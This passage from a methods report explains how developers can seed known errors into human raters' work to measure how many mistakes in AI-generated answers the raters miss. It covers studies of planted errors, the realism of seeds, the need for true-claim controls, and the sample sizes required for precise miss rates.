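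This has the same weaknesses as any knowledge check before reading. Asking about every claim would also take far too long, so it only makes sense to test a sample. Planted errors are the natural choice because the developer already knows the truth about them.

### Seeding known errors

Seeding means mixing planted errors into raters' ordinary work so that the developer can count how many they miss. Checking a rater's flags can't provide that number. *To Err Is Human* (2025) illustrates the difference with an automated checker that looked for mistakes in published AI papers. Researchers examined all 316 mistakes it flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83%, so they could judge how far to trust a flag. To measure how many mistakes the checker missed, they inserted 90 of their own, and it found 60% of them. It found two-thirds of those in mathematics and formulas, but only 56% of those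 in the text.

A developer can also create seeded errors without much expertise. Huang and colleagues began with a pilot study of the mistakes AI systems make, then altered sentences from the reports in the same ways. They only had to confirm that each alteration had introduced an error, which is much easier than checking an arbitrary claim from scratch.

Planted errors have to look like everything else. Dong and colleagues planted at most three wrong AI scores among the ten for each teaching video. The wrong scores looked no different from the others, and the raters knew that the AI could be mistaken but not that anyone had tampered with it. Dong and colleagues measured separately whether raters disagreed with a planted score and whether the raters' own revised scores moved towards it. A rater could fail on either count. Someone who doubts a claim but leaves it in place has detected the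 error without helping the person who reads the answer.

A test also needs true claims to measure false alarms, and these should be as hard to judge as the true claims in real texts. The true claims that Huang and colleagues hid had explicit citations and a narrow scope, such as a single statistic. Raters will rarely object to those, so the test probably understates how often raters reject claims that are unusual but correct.

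Planted errors can also be too easy to catch. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested an automated system that decides whether to withhold an AI model's answer to a question about a database. Some of its checks withheld every planted error of the kind they looked for, and the rest withheld between 70% and 90%. When the model made the mistake itself, the system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers. It also withheld between a third and two-fifths of the correct answers used as controls, so it barely distinguished real mistakes from correct answers. People may perform differently from an automated system, but someone who invents an error is likely to choose one they can recognize.

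The invented rater from the third illustration misses 25% of the seeds if half of them are plausible, but she misses 41% of the model's real errors if 90% of those are plausible. The developer can correct for this difference by reporting the miss rate separately for each type of error and weighting the types by how often the model makes them. That requires an estimate of how common each type is among errors that raters tend to overlook. The developer could get one by having several different checkers do an intensive review of a small random sample of approved answers, with plenty of time.

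The number of seeded errors limits how precisely a developer can measure the raters' miss rate. With 40 seeded errors and a true miss rate of 25%, the measured rate could easily fall anywhere between about 12% and 38%. Measuring it to within 5 points takes nearly 300 seeded errors. To make them as rare as the real errors of a system that is wrong 2% of the time, the developer would have to spread them over more than 14,000 claims, or about 360 reports at the 40 claims per report that Huang and colleagues sampled. Few developers will pay experts to check that many reports just to measure their miss rate. Most will plant errors more densely, as Huang and colleagues did when they altered about a fifth of the claims, and raters who keep finding errors are likely to be more alert than they would be in ordinary work.
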